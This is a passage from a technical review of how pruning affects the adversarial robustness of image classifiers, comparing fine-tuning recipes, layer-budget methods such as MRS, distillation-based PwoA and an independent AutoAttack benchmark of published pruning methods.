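| Wide ResNet, 75% by filters | 10.0% / 10.0% | 89.7% / 0.0% | 76.1% / 43.6% |
| Wide ResNet, 90% by filters | 10.0% / 10.0% | 87.6% / 0.0% | 64.4% / 34.3% |

Natural fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above the dense network's in every row, but networks that were heavily pruned and then naturally fine-tuned had little or no robustness. The clearest example is the VGG16 with 75% filter pruning. It correctly classified 87.9% of clean images, six points more than the dense VGG16, but only 2.8% of attacked images. Testing it only on clean images would suggest that pruning had improved it.

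In one case, the VGG16 with half its weights pruned, natural fine-tuning lowered robust accuracy from 40.0% to 31.8%. Heavier pruning took more rounds, and so more epochs of natural fine-tuning, which means the table doesn't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of the extra training. Sehwag and colleagues isolated the effect of fine-tuning by applying it to an unpruned network that had undergone certified training. Five epochs on clean images cut its verified accuracy from 51% to 6.5%.

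They attribute this to a conflict between the two losses, because 52% of the weights had gradients of opposite sign under natural and certified training. Random signs would disagree 50% of the time, so the measurement shows only that the two losses have little in common. That is enough for natural training to erase robustness as the weights drift away from a robust solution.

After adversarial fine-tuning, the pruned network lost no more than 3.5 points of robust accuracy in eleven of the twelve rows. The exception was the wide ResNet at 90% filter pruning, which lost 8.3 points. Clean accuracy fell more, by 12.6 points in the VGG16 and 20.7 points in the wide ResNet at the same level of filter pruning.

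Sehwag and colleagues also describe robustness as almost as stable as clean accuracy when the pruned network is not fine-tuned. This is fair for VGG16, which lost 5% of its original robust accuracy at 49% sparsity and 5% of its original clean accuracy at 59%. It fits the wide ResNet less well, because that network lost 22% of its robust accuracy and 5% of its clean accuracy at 50% sparsity.

### Matching the fine-tuning to the original training

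The same study repeated the experiment with verified accuracy at a budget of 2/255. A convolutional network with certified training had a verified accuracy of 51.0% before pruning. At 90% sparsity, this fell to 13.5% without fine-tuning, 2.0% with natural fine-tuning and 45.5% with certified fine-tuning. Each kind of fine-tuning preserved only the property it optimised. For example, adversarial fine-tuning on PGD examples preserved accuracy under PGD but lost most of the verified accuracy.

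The strength of the training mattered too. Certified fine-tuning at the same strength as the original training kept 45.5% verified accuracy at 90% sparsity and 28.5% at 98%. A weaker setting of the same method kept 41.5% at 90% sparsity and 19.0% at 98%.

This may help to explain a less encouraging result from Barsbey and colleagues, who pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet18, layer by layer, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 until it stopped improving on validation images. As they pruned more, robust accuracy fell much faster relative to clean accuracy than it had before fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning adds a vulnerability separate from the one that compressibility creates. They found the same pattern with adversarial fine-tuning.

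Fine-tuning a pruned network can raise both clean and robust accuracy and still widen the gap between them, if it restores more clean accuracy than robust accuracy. The wider gap is a problem because the network's accuracy on clean images then gives too favorable a picture of how it performs under attack.

Sehwag and colleagues saw the reverse after adversarial fine-tuning. Their VGG16, with filter pruning at 90%, kept 96% of its original robust accuracy and 85% of its clean accuracy. Different training recipes could explain the different results. Sehwag and colleagues fine-tuned only on attacked images, at the full budget of 8/255. Barsbey and colleagues normally attack half of each batch, and their general settings use a budget of 2/255 for adversarial fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with milder attacks than those in the original training would favour clean accuracy, much as weaker certified training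 did. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both recipes on the same pruned network.

### Testing each layer before cutting it

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) make the strongest claim for fine-tuning in *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, revised in 2025 as *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*. They argue that the final network depends mostly on fine-tuning and layer budgets, and little on the rule for choosing channels.

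Their method sets the layer budgets by measuring how easily a small change to each layer's weights raises the adversarial loss:

1. Attack the training images using the dense network, and record the adversarial loss.
2. Choose a layer and freeze all the others.
3. Change the layer's weights by gradient ascent, which moves them in the direction that raises the loss on those attacked images.
4. Whenever the total change exceeds a set fraction ε of the size of the layer's weights, scale it back to that limit.
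5. Record how much the loss has risen, restore the weights and go on to the next layer.

The rise in loss is the layer's module robustness sensitivity (MRS):

$$\mathrm{MRS}_\ell \approx \max_{\|\Delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon \|W_\ell\|_2} L_{\text{adv}}(W_\ell + \Delta) - L_{\text{adv}}(W_\ell)$$

The suggested ε is 8/255, so the test changes a layer by about 3% of its size. Layers with a high MRS should lose fewer channels. If μ is the average MRS, the budget for layer ℓ starts as

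$$p_\ell = r - \frac{\mathrm{MRS}_\ell - \mu}{\max_j |\mathrm{MRS}_j - \mu|}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

Here r is the target share of channels to remove, and r_min and r_max are the limits for any one layer. The method clips each budget to those limits, then scales them all by the same factor so that they average r.

Suppose three layers have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the target is 50%, and the limits are 20% and 80%. The formula gives 90%, 70% and −10%. Clipping changes these to 80%, 70% and 20%, which average 56.7%. Rescaling them to average 50% gives 71%, 62% and 18%. The most sensitive layer ends up slightly below the 20% minimum because rescaling happens after clipping.

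This formula comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a different one, which splits the target across the layers in proportion to 1/MRS. Those budgets add up to the target instead of averaging to it, so a 50% target in a 16-layer network would remove about 3% of the channels in a typical layer. The appendix formula fixes this, but it counts every layer equally regardless of size, so two networks with the same average budget can save different amounts of computation.

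Bai and colleagues found that the deeper layers of a ResNet18 were generally the most sensitive on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. MAD's saliency scores instead pointed to the earliest layers, and HARP also kept more of those layers. Both results can be true, because MAD scores single weights and MRS tests whole layers. A late layer with millions of weights may matter a lot even if each weight hardly matters. The two approaches would still protect different parts of a network.

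MRS is also based on a much smaller change than the pruning whose effect it is used to predict. It measures a layer's sensitivity to the worst possible change of 3% of the weights' norm, while removing half of the layer's channels changes the weights by 71% of their norm, if all channels have the same norm. A layer that is sensitive to the smaller change may not be the one most harmed by losing half its channels.

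Once the budgets are set, the channels within each layer are picked by an ordinary rule, such as weight magnitude or Molchanov and colleagues' first-order Taylor score. In the revised version, the pruned network is then fine-tuned for 90 epochs, by default with TRADES and ten-step PGD at 8/255.

### Robustness created after pruning

On Tiny-ImageNet, a network pruned with the Taylor score reached 7.46% accuracy under PGD without adversarial fine-tuning and 21.30% with it. On CIFAR-10, three selection rules followed by the same fine-tuning gave results within about one point of each other on ResNet and about two on VGG. Bai and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the choice of rule hardly matters.

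Their ablation adds the parts of the method one at a time. They fine-tuned these networks on a mixture of clean images and 20% FGSM examples. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, with the share of computation removed in brackets.

| Network and selection rule | Natural fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning and MRS budgets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16, magnitude | 9.67% (51%) | 20.28% (51%) | 21.32% (55%) |
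| VGG16, magnitude | 9.89% (64%) | 18.86% (64%) | 19.43% (69%) |
| ResNet18, magnitude | 6.13% (91%) | 13.91% (91%) | 15.80% (91%) |
| ResNet18, magnitude | 10.78% (52%) | 10.78% (52%) | 21.06% (56%) |
| MobileViT, Taylor | 16.29% (64%) | 22.33% (64%) | 26.20% (61%) |
| MobileViT, magnitude | 14.88% (83%) | 18.23% (83%) | 23.62% (80%) |

In the first three rows, adversarial fine-tuning added 8 to 11 points, and the MRS budgets added another one or two. MobileViT, a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer, gained about as much from the budgets as from the fine-tuning, though the versions with MRS budgets also kept slightly more of their computation.

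The fourth row probably contains a copying error. The score of 10.78% is the same with and without adversarial fine-tuning, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 48.36% to 66.79% in the same comparison. The budgets appear to double robust accuracy in this row, which makes it look like the best evidence for MRS.

A more basic problem is that the dense networks in this ablation had no adversarial training. The dense ResNet18 scored 12.45% under PGD, while the pruned version scored 21.06% after 90 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues didn't give the dense network the same fine-tuning, so their comparison can't establish how much robustness was lost to pruning. The loss would be about nine points if the fine-tuned dense network reached 30%, and zero if it reached only 21%.

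The attack also seems weak. The dense VGG16 and MobileViT kept 15% and 21% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, although they had trained only on clean images. Sehwag and colleagues measured 0.0% at the same budget after heavy filter pruning and natural fine-tuning. The step size may be the reason. In one place the paper sets each of the 20 steps to a twentieth of the budget, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Elsewhere it gives a step of 2/255, which would not have this problem.

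The pruned ResNet18 with MRS budgets scored 67.21% under FGSM but 21.06% under PGD. This 46-point gap suggests that training on FGSM examples mostly taught the pruned network to resist FGSM. A dense ResNet18 trained with TRADES, which another group used as a starting point for pruning, had a gap of only 6 points, scoring 58.97% under FGSM and 52.92% under PGD.

When Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet56 entirely on attacked images, its clean accuracy fell to 23.00%, but it classified 46.49% of images correctly under PGD. The PGD figure cannot be a true measure of robustness, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best attack can never exceed clean accuracy. The network had perhaps learned to recognise the pattern that the attack adds, which is a known risk when all the training examples come from a one-step attack. Sehwag and colleagues also trained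 only on attacked images but kept about 80% clean accuracy at moderate sparsity.

The revised paper compares its method with published ones, but it is hard to tell how small the networks are. The same percentages are labeled as sparsity in one table and as reductions in computation in another. These measures can differ widely, as they did in the VGG16 network that Han and colleagues pruned.

One of its pruned VGG16 networks has a reported robust accuracy of 55.39%, which is higher than that of the adversarially trained dense VGG16 networks that the rival methods start from in the benchmark by Piras and colleagues. The gap is more likely due to differences in training or evaluation than to pruning. Measuring how much robustness pruning preserved requires comparing the pruned network with the dense network it was pruned from, trained and attacked in the same way.

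### Does the selection rule still matter?

Every pruning rule in the comparison had the same training and faced the same attack, so these weaknesses do not refute the claim that the rules perform about equally after fine-tuning. But the claim seems to contradict the test by Lee and colleagues, in which a VGG16 pruned at random to 90% sparsity lost more than five points, even after adversarial training.

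The length of retraining explains little of this, since Lee and colleagues trained for 60 epochs and Bai and colleagues for 90. The amount removed explains more. In the comparison of rules on CIFAR-10, pruning cut computation by 52% to 58%. If every layer loses the same share of its channels, that share is about a third, because a layer's computation depends on the number of input channels multiplied by the number of output channels. The remaining two thirds can probably relearn what the removed channels did. A network left with a tenth of its weights has much less capacity to do so.

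The two studies also differed in whether they pruned whole channels or individual connections. After channel pruning, the surviving channels keep all their connections to one another, and fine-tuning can give those connections any values. Unstructured pruning permanently deletes individual connections. In the first layer of VGG16, each filter has 27 weights, so random pruning at 90% sparsity leaves it with about three.

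That example also suggests that layer budgets matter. Random removal takes about the same share of weights from every layer, while pruning by the saliency scores of Lee and colleagues spared the early layers. In the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, changing only the layer budgets raised a magnitude-pruned VGG16 by 4.6 points at 90% sparsity, and that difference remained after fine-tuning. Layer budgets could therefore account for most of the disadvantage of random removal.

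Finally, comparing a sensible pruning rule with random removal shows a larger gap than comparing two sensible rules. On the same VGG16, magnitude pruning finished 2.7 points behind the saliency scores, close to the two-point spread that Bai and colleagues found on VGG. Similarly, in the S2AP experiments of Piras and colleagues, fine-tuning closed nearly all of the gap between two trained masks, even at 99% sparsity.

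Bai and colleagues did include random removal in another experiment, on a ResNet34 for Tiny-ImageNet. With 75% of the computation removed, the accuracy under PGD depended on both the rule and the learning-rate schedule:

| Selection rule | Learning rate lowered in steps | Learning rate lowered smoothly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Magnitude | 13.30% | 9.57% |
| Random | 10.84% | 8.89% |

Changing the schedule lowered magnitude pruning's score by 3.7 points, and changing the rule lowered the score by 2.5 points under the better schedule. This supports the argument that the details of fine-tuning deserve as much attention as the rule. Plain stochastic gradient descent also beat the Adam optimiser, by a margin that grew with the pruning ratio. The absolute differences are small partly because the scores are low. In relative terms, random removal gave 18% lower robust accuracy than magnitude pruning,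 and 12% lower than the saliency scores in the VGG16 of Lee and colleagues.

The evidence suggests that adversarial fine-tuning removes most of the difference between sensible pruning rules when structured pruning is moderate and layer budgets are reasonable. At higher sparsity, the choice of which weights to prune matters more. Zhao and Wressnegger found that learning the pruning scores became increasingly important as compression rose from 99% to 99.9%.

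### When fine-tuning is training a small network

If fine-tuning is long enough, the pruned network may retain nothing from the original network except its architecture. Pruning would then be an indirect way of choosing an architecture for a small network, and the robustness would come from adversarial training. This is partly true by design in the ablation by Bai and colleagues, because the original networks had no adversarial training. The pruned networks had to learn their robustness during fine-tuning, although they inherited features that help with clean images.

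One control would test how much the parent network contributes. It keeps the pruned network's mask or layer widths, replaces its weights with random ones, and trains it adversarially for as many epochs as the parent's training and the fine-tuning combined. If this network is as robust as the fine-tuned one, the inherited weights added no robustness. A second control would train the dense network for the same number of extra epochs as the pruned one, to measure how much robustness pruning removes when both have had equal training.

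Sehwag and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first control. They randomly removed the same fraction of filters from every layer of a VGG16, then trained the smaller network adversarially from scratch.

| Pruning ratio | Trained from scratch, clean / robust | Pruned and fine-tuned, clean / robust |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 78.3% / 44.9% | 80.5% / 45.3% |
| 75% | 72.1% / 42.7% | 75.5% / 47.6% |
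| 90% | 59.2% / 37.8% | 69.0% / 41.6% |

The same fine-tuned network at 75% has a clean accuracy of 78.5% in their other table. At 50%, the two approaches gave nearly the same robust accuracy, so starting from the large parent network helped little. At 90%, pruning gave accuracy 3.8 points higher under attack and almost 10 points higher on clean images.

Some of that lead may come from the layer widths. The networks trained from scratch had every layer cut equally, while the pruning method apparently cut some layers more than others, since at 90% it removed every filter in some layers of another network. Training time also differed, because the pruned VGG16 had up to 200 epochs of fine-tuning after its parent's training.

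The other control is missing, and it seems to matter. The dense VGG16 scored 43.3%, less than the half-width network trained from scratch and 4.3 points less than the network pruned by 75%. A larger network should be able to match a smaller one, so the dense network could probably have scored higher. Robust overfitting, which Chen and colleagues saw in a dense ResNet18, would produce the same pattern. Either way, part of pruning's apparent success comes from a weak baseline.

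Unstructured sparsity also makes training from scratch harder. In their later HYDRA paper, Sehwag and colleagues trained sparse networks adversarially from the start. A small VGG network at 75% sparsity reached only 74% of its dense counterpart's robust accuracy. Larger networks lost robust accuracy more slowly, but still faster than they lost clean accuracy. Starting from a robust dense network is therefore most useful when the final network is very small for its task.

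### Copying the dense network instead of attacking

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a lot of computation because every batch needs a new attack. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents PwoA, a method for someone who downloads a robust network and wants to shrink it without that computation. PwoA uses only clean images and trains the pruned network to copy the dense network's outputs, a technique called distillation.

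For each image, the dense network T and the pruned network h turn their scores into probabilities, after dividing the scores by a temperature τ that makes the probabilities more even. PwoA then minimises

$$L_D = \tau^2 \, \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathrm{KL}\big(h^\tau(x),\, T^\tau(x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The formula does not use the image's label. If a robust network gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 25% chance of showing a dog, the pruned network learns to give the same probabilities. Training on the label would push it towards 100% for the cat, which it could reach by relying on fine details that an attacker can easily change.

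Distillation also does less damage than training on labels because it leaves an unpruned network unchanged. Before pruning, the two networks are identical, so L_D and its gradient are both zero. Natural fine-tuning changes even an unpruned network immediately, as the drop in verified accuracy from 51% to 6.5% showed.

PwoA adds a second term based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other:

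$$L_H = \lambda_x \sum_\ell \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_\ell) - \lambda_y \sum_\ell \mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_\ell)$$

X is the image, Y its label and Z_ℓ the output of layer ℓ. The first sum penalizes details of the image that remain in the layers' outputs, including any that an attacker might alter. The second rewards information that identifies the class. PwoA chooses the weights with ADMM, as Ye and colleagues did, but it uses no attack and replaces the adversarial loss with these two terms. It prunes for 50 epochs and fine-tunes for 100.

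The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The dense network scored 88.2% / 52.6%.

| Sparsity | Labels only | Distillation | Distillation and HSIC | The same, with 20% attacked images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 93.6% / 0.0% | 88.7% / 48.3% | 88.5% / 49.0% | 88.1% / 51.1% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% / 0.0% | 88.4% / 44.9% | 88.7% / 46.1% | 88.1% / 50.1% |
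| 93.8% | 92.9% / 0.0% | 88.3% / 42.0% | 88.5% / 43.3% | 88.1% / 48.4% |

Distillation accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and HSIC added about one point. Adding HSIC to training on labels still left accuracy at 0.0% under AutoAttack on both CIFAR datasets, though it helped on handwritten digits.

Adding the ordinary classification loss, which uses the labels, reduced robustness even at a small weight. On CIFAR-100 at 75% sparsity, Jian and colleagues tested weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. As the weight increased, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.4% to 25.3%, 22.5% and 0.1%, while clean accuracy rose from 60.9% to 78.7%.

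At 93.8% sparsity, a pruned network fine-tuned to copy its parent on clean images alone was as accurate as the parent on clean images but 9.3 points less robust. Matching the parent's answers on clean images does not guarantee the same answers on attacked ones, and the difference grows as the pruned network becomes less able to imitate its parent. Replacing a fifth of the clean images with attacked ones recovered about half of the lost robustness.

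Jian and colleagues report that HYDRA and the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues needed four to seven times as much training time to match PwoA, and never matched it on CIFAR-100. The comparison somewhat favours PwoA, because both of the other methods were built to use attacked images, and HYDRA fine-tuned with TRADES while the dense wide ResNet had been trained with a different adversarial method. HYDRA did better on networks originally trained with TRADES, which also suggests that fine-tuning should match the original training.

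They also trained narrower networks from scratch on PGD examples, with about as many parameters as the pruned ones. At 93.8% sparsity, the pruned network was more robust than the narrow one by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on CIFAR-100. We can't attribute this gap to inherited weights alone, because the narrow networks had plain adversarial training and no robust network to copy. The narrow networks would also run much faster on ordinary hardware.

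### How often to prune

Pruning in rounds requires choosing how much adversarial training to do between them. With too little, the network is still recovering from one round of pruning when the next begins, so its weights are a poor guide to what can be removed. Too much leaves little time to train the final network. Sehwag and colleagues used a fixed schedule of five epochs per round.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive robust optimization method based on structured pruning and adversarial training*, update the pruning mask during adversarial training and adjust how often they switch between pruning and training. They use an exploration–exploitation strategy, sometimes trying new switching frequencies and otherwise keeping to those that have worked well.

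On a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues report gains in robust accuracy of 10.3 points at 70% sparsity and 15.5 points above 90%. The comparison with the same method at a fixed frequency is more informative, because only the schedule changes. The adaptive version gained 1.3 to 8.5 points of robust accuracy and 0.8 to 3.6 points of clean accuracy over the fixed one. The largest of these gains exceeds the differences between most selection rules after fine-tuning. How much of it a well-chosen fixed schedule could match depends on how many frequencies one tries, and they present the reduced manual tuning as one of the method's main benefits.

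## Independent re-evaluation of published pruning methods

Researchers who propose a pruning method usually train the dense network, choose the methods to compare it with and run the attacks themselves, so scores from two papers can differ for many reasons besides the pruning method. Piras and colleagues removed some of these differences in their benchmark by running the published code themselves and attacking every network in the same way.

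### A common test

The survey covers more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness, 26 of which propose a new method. Fifteen of the methods prune after adversarial training, six before it and five during it. Only nine of the 26 papers used AutoAttack according to the survey's text, or ten according to its table. Most of the others relied on PGD, in three cases with fewer than ten steps. Some of these papers came out before AutoAttack existed.

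Piras and colleagues could run the code for eleven pruning methods, and they report results for ten. All ten can remove individual weights, and four can also remove filters. The researchers pruned ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, to 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity for individual weights and to 50%, 75% and 90% for filters. They planned 168 networks, but a few failed to train. They ran AutoAttack on the full test set with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

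Each method in the benchmark kept its own recipe for adversarial training, so the methods differ in more than how they prune. The main change Piras and colleagues made was to train HYDRA without the extra data it originally used, to make the comparison fair.

### Losses against the dense parent

Five of the ten methods start from a trained dense network, so the accuracy lost to pruning is the dense network's accuracy minus the pruned network's. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack after pruning individual weights, with the change from the original dense network in brackets.

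| Method | Dense parent | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% (−0.74) | 42.56% (−1.86) | 37.21% (−7.21) |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% (−3.58) | 42.45% (−4.47) | 38.80% (−8.12) |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% (−4.08) | 45.69% (−3.79) | 45.50% (−3.98) |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% (−4.13) | 41.25% (−8.23) | 28.95% (−20.53) |
| MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% (−2.40) | 38.96% (−4.54) | 29.26% (−14.24) |
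| Flying Bird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| Robust Bird | – | 43.35% | 44.60% | 37.08% |
| Twin-Rep | – | 42.93% | 41.47% | 36.10% |

At 90% sparsity, ranking the first five methods by smallest drop in score gives almost the opposite order to ranking them by highest final score. HARP and PwoA have the highest final scores but drop the most, while ADMM drops less than a point but starts from a weaker unpruned network. At 99% sparsity, HARP is best by both measures.

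PwoA's collapse at 99% sparsity fits the earlier finding that a pruned network copies its parent less well as it shrinks. On VGG16, PwoA had already lost 14.6 points at 90%, while HYDRA gained a point and MAD, ADMM and HARP lost between 0.5 and 2.3. At 99%, HARP lost 3.1 points and the others lost at least 7.

HARP and Flying Bird were the only methods to stay above 40% at 99% sparsity on both networks. Piras and colleagues suggest this is because both methods adjust the layer budgets during training, and their LAMP control supports the idea.

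### Four different results for HARP

On ResNet18, HARP loses about four points of robust accuracy whether the network keeps a tenth of its weights or a hundredth, while clean accuracy rises by about two points. This pattern looks strange because a loss caused by pruning should grow with sparsity.

Other runs of HARP suggest an explanation. Each cell in the next table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

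| Run | Dense | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.4% / 45.4% | 83.1% / 45.5% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, TRADES | 81.3% / 49.5% | – | 77.9% / 45.5% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, training on PGD examples | 82.9% / 45.3% | – | 80.1% / 45.6% |
| S2AP experiments, TRADES | 81.6% / 49.4% | 81.6% / 49.5% | 80.7% / 42.2% |

The benchmark's dense parent has exactly the same scores as Zhao and Wressnegger's TRADES network. After pruning, its scores resemble those of Zhao and Wressnegger's dense network trained on PGD examples. The benchmark may therefore have started from a TRADES network, then pruned and fine-tuned it with ordinary adversarial training. That switch alone would lower robustness by about four points and raise clean accuracy by one or two points at any sparsity. This is only a guess, because Piras and colleagues do not say which loss they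 used when pruning and fine-tuning with HARP.

The S2AP experiments suggest the same conclusion. Piras, Zhao and colleagues used TRADES for all three stages, and their HARP network lost no robustness at 90% sparsity. It still scored 49.6% when they pruned channels to reduce computation to a quarter of the original, which is roughly equivalent to removing half the channels. In the benchmark, HARP scored only 42.7% with half its filters removed.

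The same explanation does not work at 99% sparsity. Zhao and Wressnegger also used TRADES throughout, with the same training attack, 20 epochs for the mask and 100 for fine-tuning. Their network lost 4.0 points, while the S2AP network lost 7.1. The S2AP network was better on clean images and worse under attack, which is what a smaller weight on the TRADES penalty would produce, but there is no direct evidence that the penalty weights differed.

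At 90% sparsity, HARP preserves either all or 92% of its parent network's robustness, depending on who ran the experiment. Its lead over HYDRA is more stable. At 99% sparsity, HARP scored 3.5 to 6.7 points higher than HYDRA in all four sets of runs.

### Filters and single weights

Both kinds of pruning appear in the benchmark at 90%. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at that level.

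| Method | ResNet18, single weights | ResNet18, filters | VGG16, single weights | VGG16, filters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ADMM | 43.68% | 37.30% | 39.92% | 31.79% |
| HARP | 45.40% | 41.59% | 42.83% | 35.62% |
| PwoA | 45.35% | 28.56% | 30.49% | 18.39% |
| Twin-Rep | 42.93% | 44.30% | 41.84% | 42.14% |

For three of the methods, removing filters lowered scores by 4 to 17 points more than removing single weights did. The exception, Twin-Rep, scored slightly higher after filter pruning, possibly because its channel version mixes the channels during training.

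Comparing filter pruning with unstructured pruning at the same sparsity is probably unfair to filter pruning, because Piras and colleagues define sparsity as the share removed of whatever unit the method prunes. Removing 90% of the filters from every layer leaves a typical layer with only about 1% of its weights, since the layer loses inputs as well as outputs. A closer match would be unstructured pruning at 99% sparsity, where ADMM scored 37.21% on ResNet18 and PwoA 28.95%, both within half a point of their filter-pruning results. HARP would still do better with unstructured pruning, and Twin-Rep would do much better with filter pruning (44.30%, against 36.10% unstructured). Piras and colleagues do not report how many weights remained, so the 1% figure is an estimate.

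Results on SVHN were less consistent. Twin-Rep did better when pruning single weights, by 1.6 points on ResNet18 and 0.7 points on VGG16. HARP's two versions were almost equal on ResNet18, at 45.39% and 45.25%, and both beat the 42.08% of the dense network they were pruned from. At 99% sparsity, however, HARP fell to 34.42% when pruning single weights.

Some SVHN results make little sense as effects of pruning, because scores rose when more of the network was removed. Twin-Rep scored 37.33% on ResNet18 with half the filters removed and 45.10% with 90% removed. Flying Bird scored 39.81% at 90% sparsity and 47.43% at 95%. Piras and colleagues had to extend the code of five methods to SVHN and had trouble training several networks, so they base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

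### How much the original papers overstated robustness

Many papers report PGD results for most of their networks and AutoAttack results for only a few. For CIFAR-10, Piras and colleagues set the published PGD figures beside their own AutoAttack figures for networks of similar sparsity. These are the results for removing single weights:

| Network and method | Sparsity | Published, PGD | Re-run, AutoAttack | Difference in points |
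|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet18, Twin-Rep | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| ResNet18, Twin-Rep | 95% | 47.10% | 41.47% | 5.63 |
| ResNet18, Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| ResNet18, Robust Bird | 95% | 47.53% | 44.60% | 2.93 |
| ResNet18, Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| ResNet18, Flying Bird | 95% | 49.62% | 46.10% | 3.52 |
| ResNet18, ADMM | 93.75% published, 90% re-run | 47.00% | 43.68% | 3.32 |
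| VGG16, Robust Bird | 90% | 47.09% | 41.62% | 5.47 |
| VGG16, Flying Bird | 90% | 48.45% | 43.95% | 4.50 |
| VGG16, ADMM | 93.75% published, 90% re-run | 45.00% | 39.92% | 5.08 |

For filter pruning, the differences were between 1.7 and 3.3 points. (The benchmark's own table prints 3.32 for Flying Bird at 95% and 5.74 for Robust Bird on VGG16, but subtracting the scores gives 3.52 and 5.47.)

These differences could come from the attack or the trained network, because both changed. Zhao and Wressnegger ran several attacks on the same networks, which isolates the effect of the attack. Their dense ResNet18, trained on PGD examples, scored 50.1% under ten-step PGD. AutoPGD, which sets its own step size, used the same kind of loss with 50 steps and five restarts and lowered the score to 47.8%. The full AutoAttack ensemble lowered it to 45.3%. About half of the total drop came from the stronger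 PGD search, and the rest from the ensemble's other losses and attacks.

Across the dense CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD or TRADES, accuracy was 3.7 to 5.5 points higher under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack, which is enough to account for most of the overstatement in the table. Twin-Rep's 6.4-point overstatement probably also includes some difference in training.

If PGD overstates the robust accuracy of the dense and pruned networks by the same amount, the measured drop from pruning is still correct. This was roughly true of HARP on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet18 trained with TRADES and pruned to 99% sparsity lost 3.0 points under PGD and 4.0 under AutoAttack.

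On SVHN, pruning seemed harmless under PGD but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhao and Wressnegger's dense TRADES network scored 57.1% under PGD, and the HARP network at 99% sparsity scored 57.8%. Under AutoAttack, the dense network scored 42.1% and the pruned network scored 36.4%.

Weak attacks can also hide the effect of extra sparsity. In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) had earlier run AutoAttack on twelve CIFAR-10 networks pruned with HYDRA, ADMM or ATMC, which combines adversarial training with pruning, factorisation and quantisation. Eleven scored 1.2 to 7.1 points lower than reported.

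The networks form six pairs, each with one network at 90% sparsity and one at 95%. In the reported figures, the sparser network is more robust in three of the pairs. Under AutoAttack, it is less robust in all six, by 1.1 to 2.3 points. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points because the test used only 1,000 images, so any single pair is weak evidence. The six pairs together are stronger evidence, because robustness fell in every pair and both networks in each pair were tested on the same images.

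### Robustness at other budgets

All these figures are for a budget of 8/255. A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget. AutoAttack searches within a fixed budget, so it would need a separate run for each point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, so a single run gives the whole curve.

Suppose the smallest changes that make a network misclassify five images are 0 (the network is already wrong), 3/255, 7/255, 10/255 and 20/255. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 2/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255.

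In the benchmark, Piras and colleagues plotted robustness against perturbation budget for networks pruned with HARP, Flying Bird and HYDRA on CIFAR-10, using a minimum-norm attack called HO-FMN. For each network, they tuned the attack's settings on 2,048 images and then used the best settings to attack the remaining images. HARP was the most robust at small budgets, and HYDRA was the most robust at large ones. Flying Bird usually led only in a narrow range of budgets around 8/255.

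Part of this follows from clean accuracy, the starting point of every curve. On ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, HARP had 83.4% clean accuracy, Flying Bird 80.7% and HYDRA 76.7%. HYDRA starts lowest and declines more slowly. It fine-tunes with TRADES, which gives up some clean accuracy for robustness, so the slower decline may come from its training loss rather than from which weights it keeps.

When the attacker's perturbation budget is unknown, the curve of robustness across budgets is a better guide to choosing a network than the score at 8/255 alone. The published curves leave out the original dense networks, though, so they show which pruned network is the most robust at each budget but not how much robustness each one kept.

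### Which images a pruned network loses

*Samples on Thin Ice* also examines which images a network misclassifies after pruning. Piras and colleagues used a minimum-norm attack to measure how far each CIFAR-10 test image lies from the dense network's decision boundary. They then compared the dense and pruned networks' predictions on the unaltered images.

Pruning changed more classifications than the net change in accuracy shows. Compared with the dense network, the ADMM ResNet18 at 90% sparsity newly misclassified 3.7% of the test images and corrected 5.0%. Clean accuracy therefore rose by 1.3 points, although almost 9% of the images had switched between right and wrong. Across the twelve networks, pruning caused new errors on 3.2% to 6.0% of the images and corrected 1.1% to 5.0%.

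The lost images were mostly close to the boundary. A randomly chosen lost image was closer than a randomly chosen kept image with a probability of 89% to 96%, depending on the network, compared with 50% by chance. The corrected images also tended to be closer to the boundary than those that both networks got wrong, but the probability was lower, at 64% to 80%.

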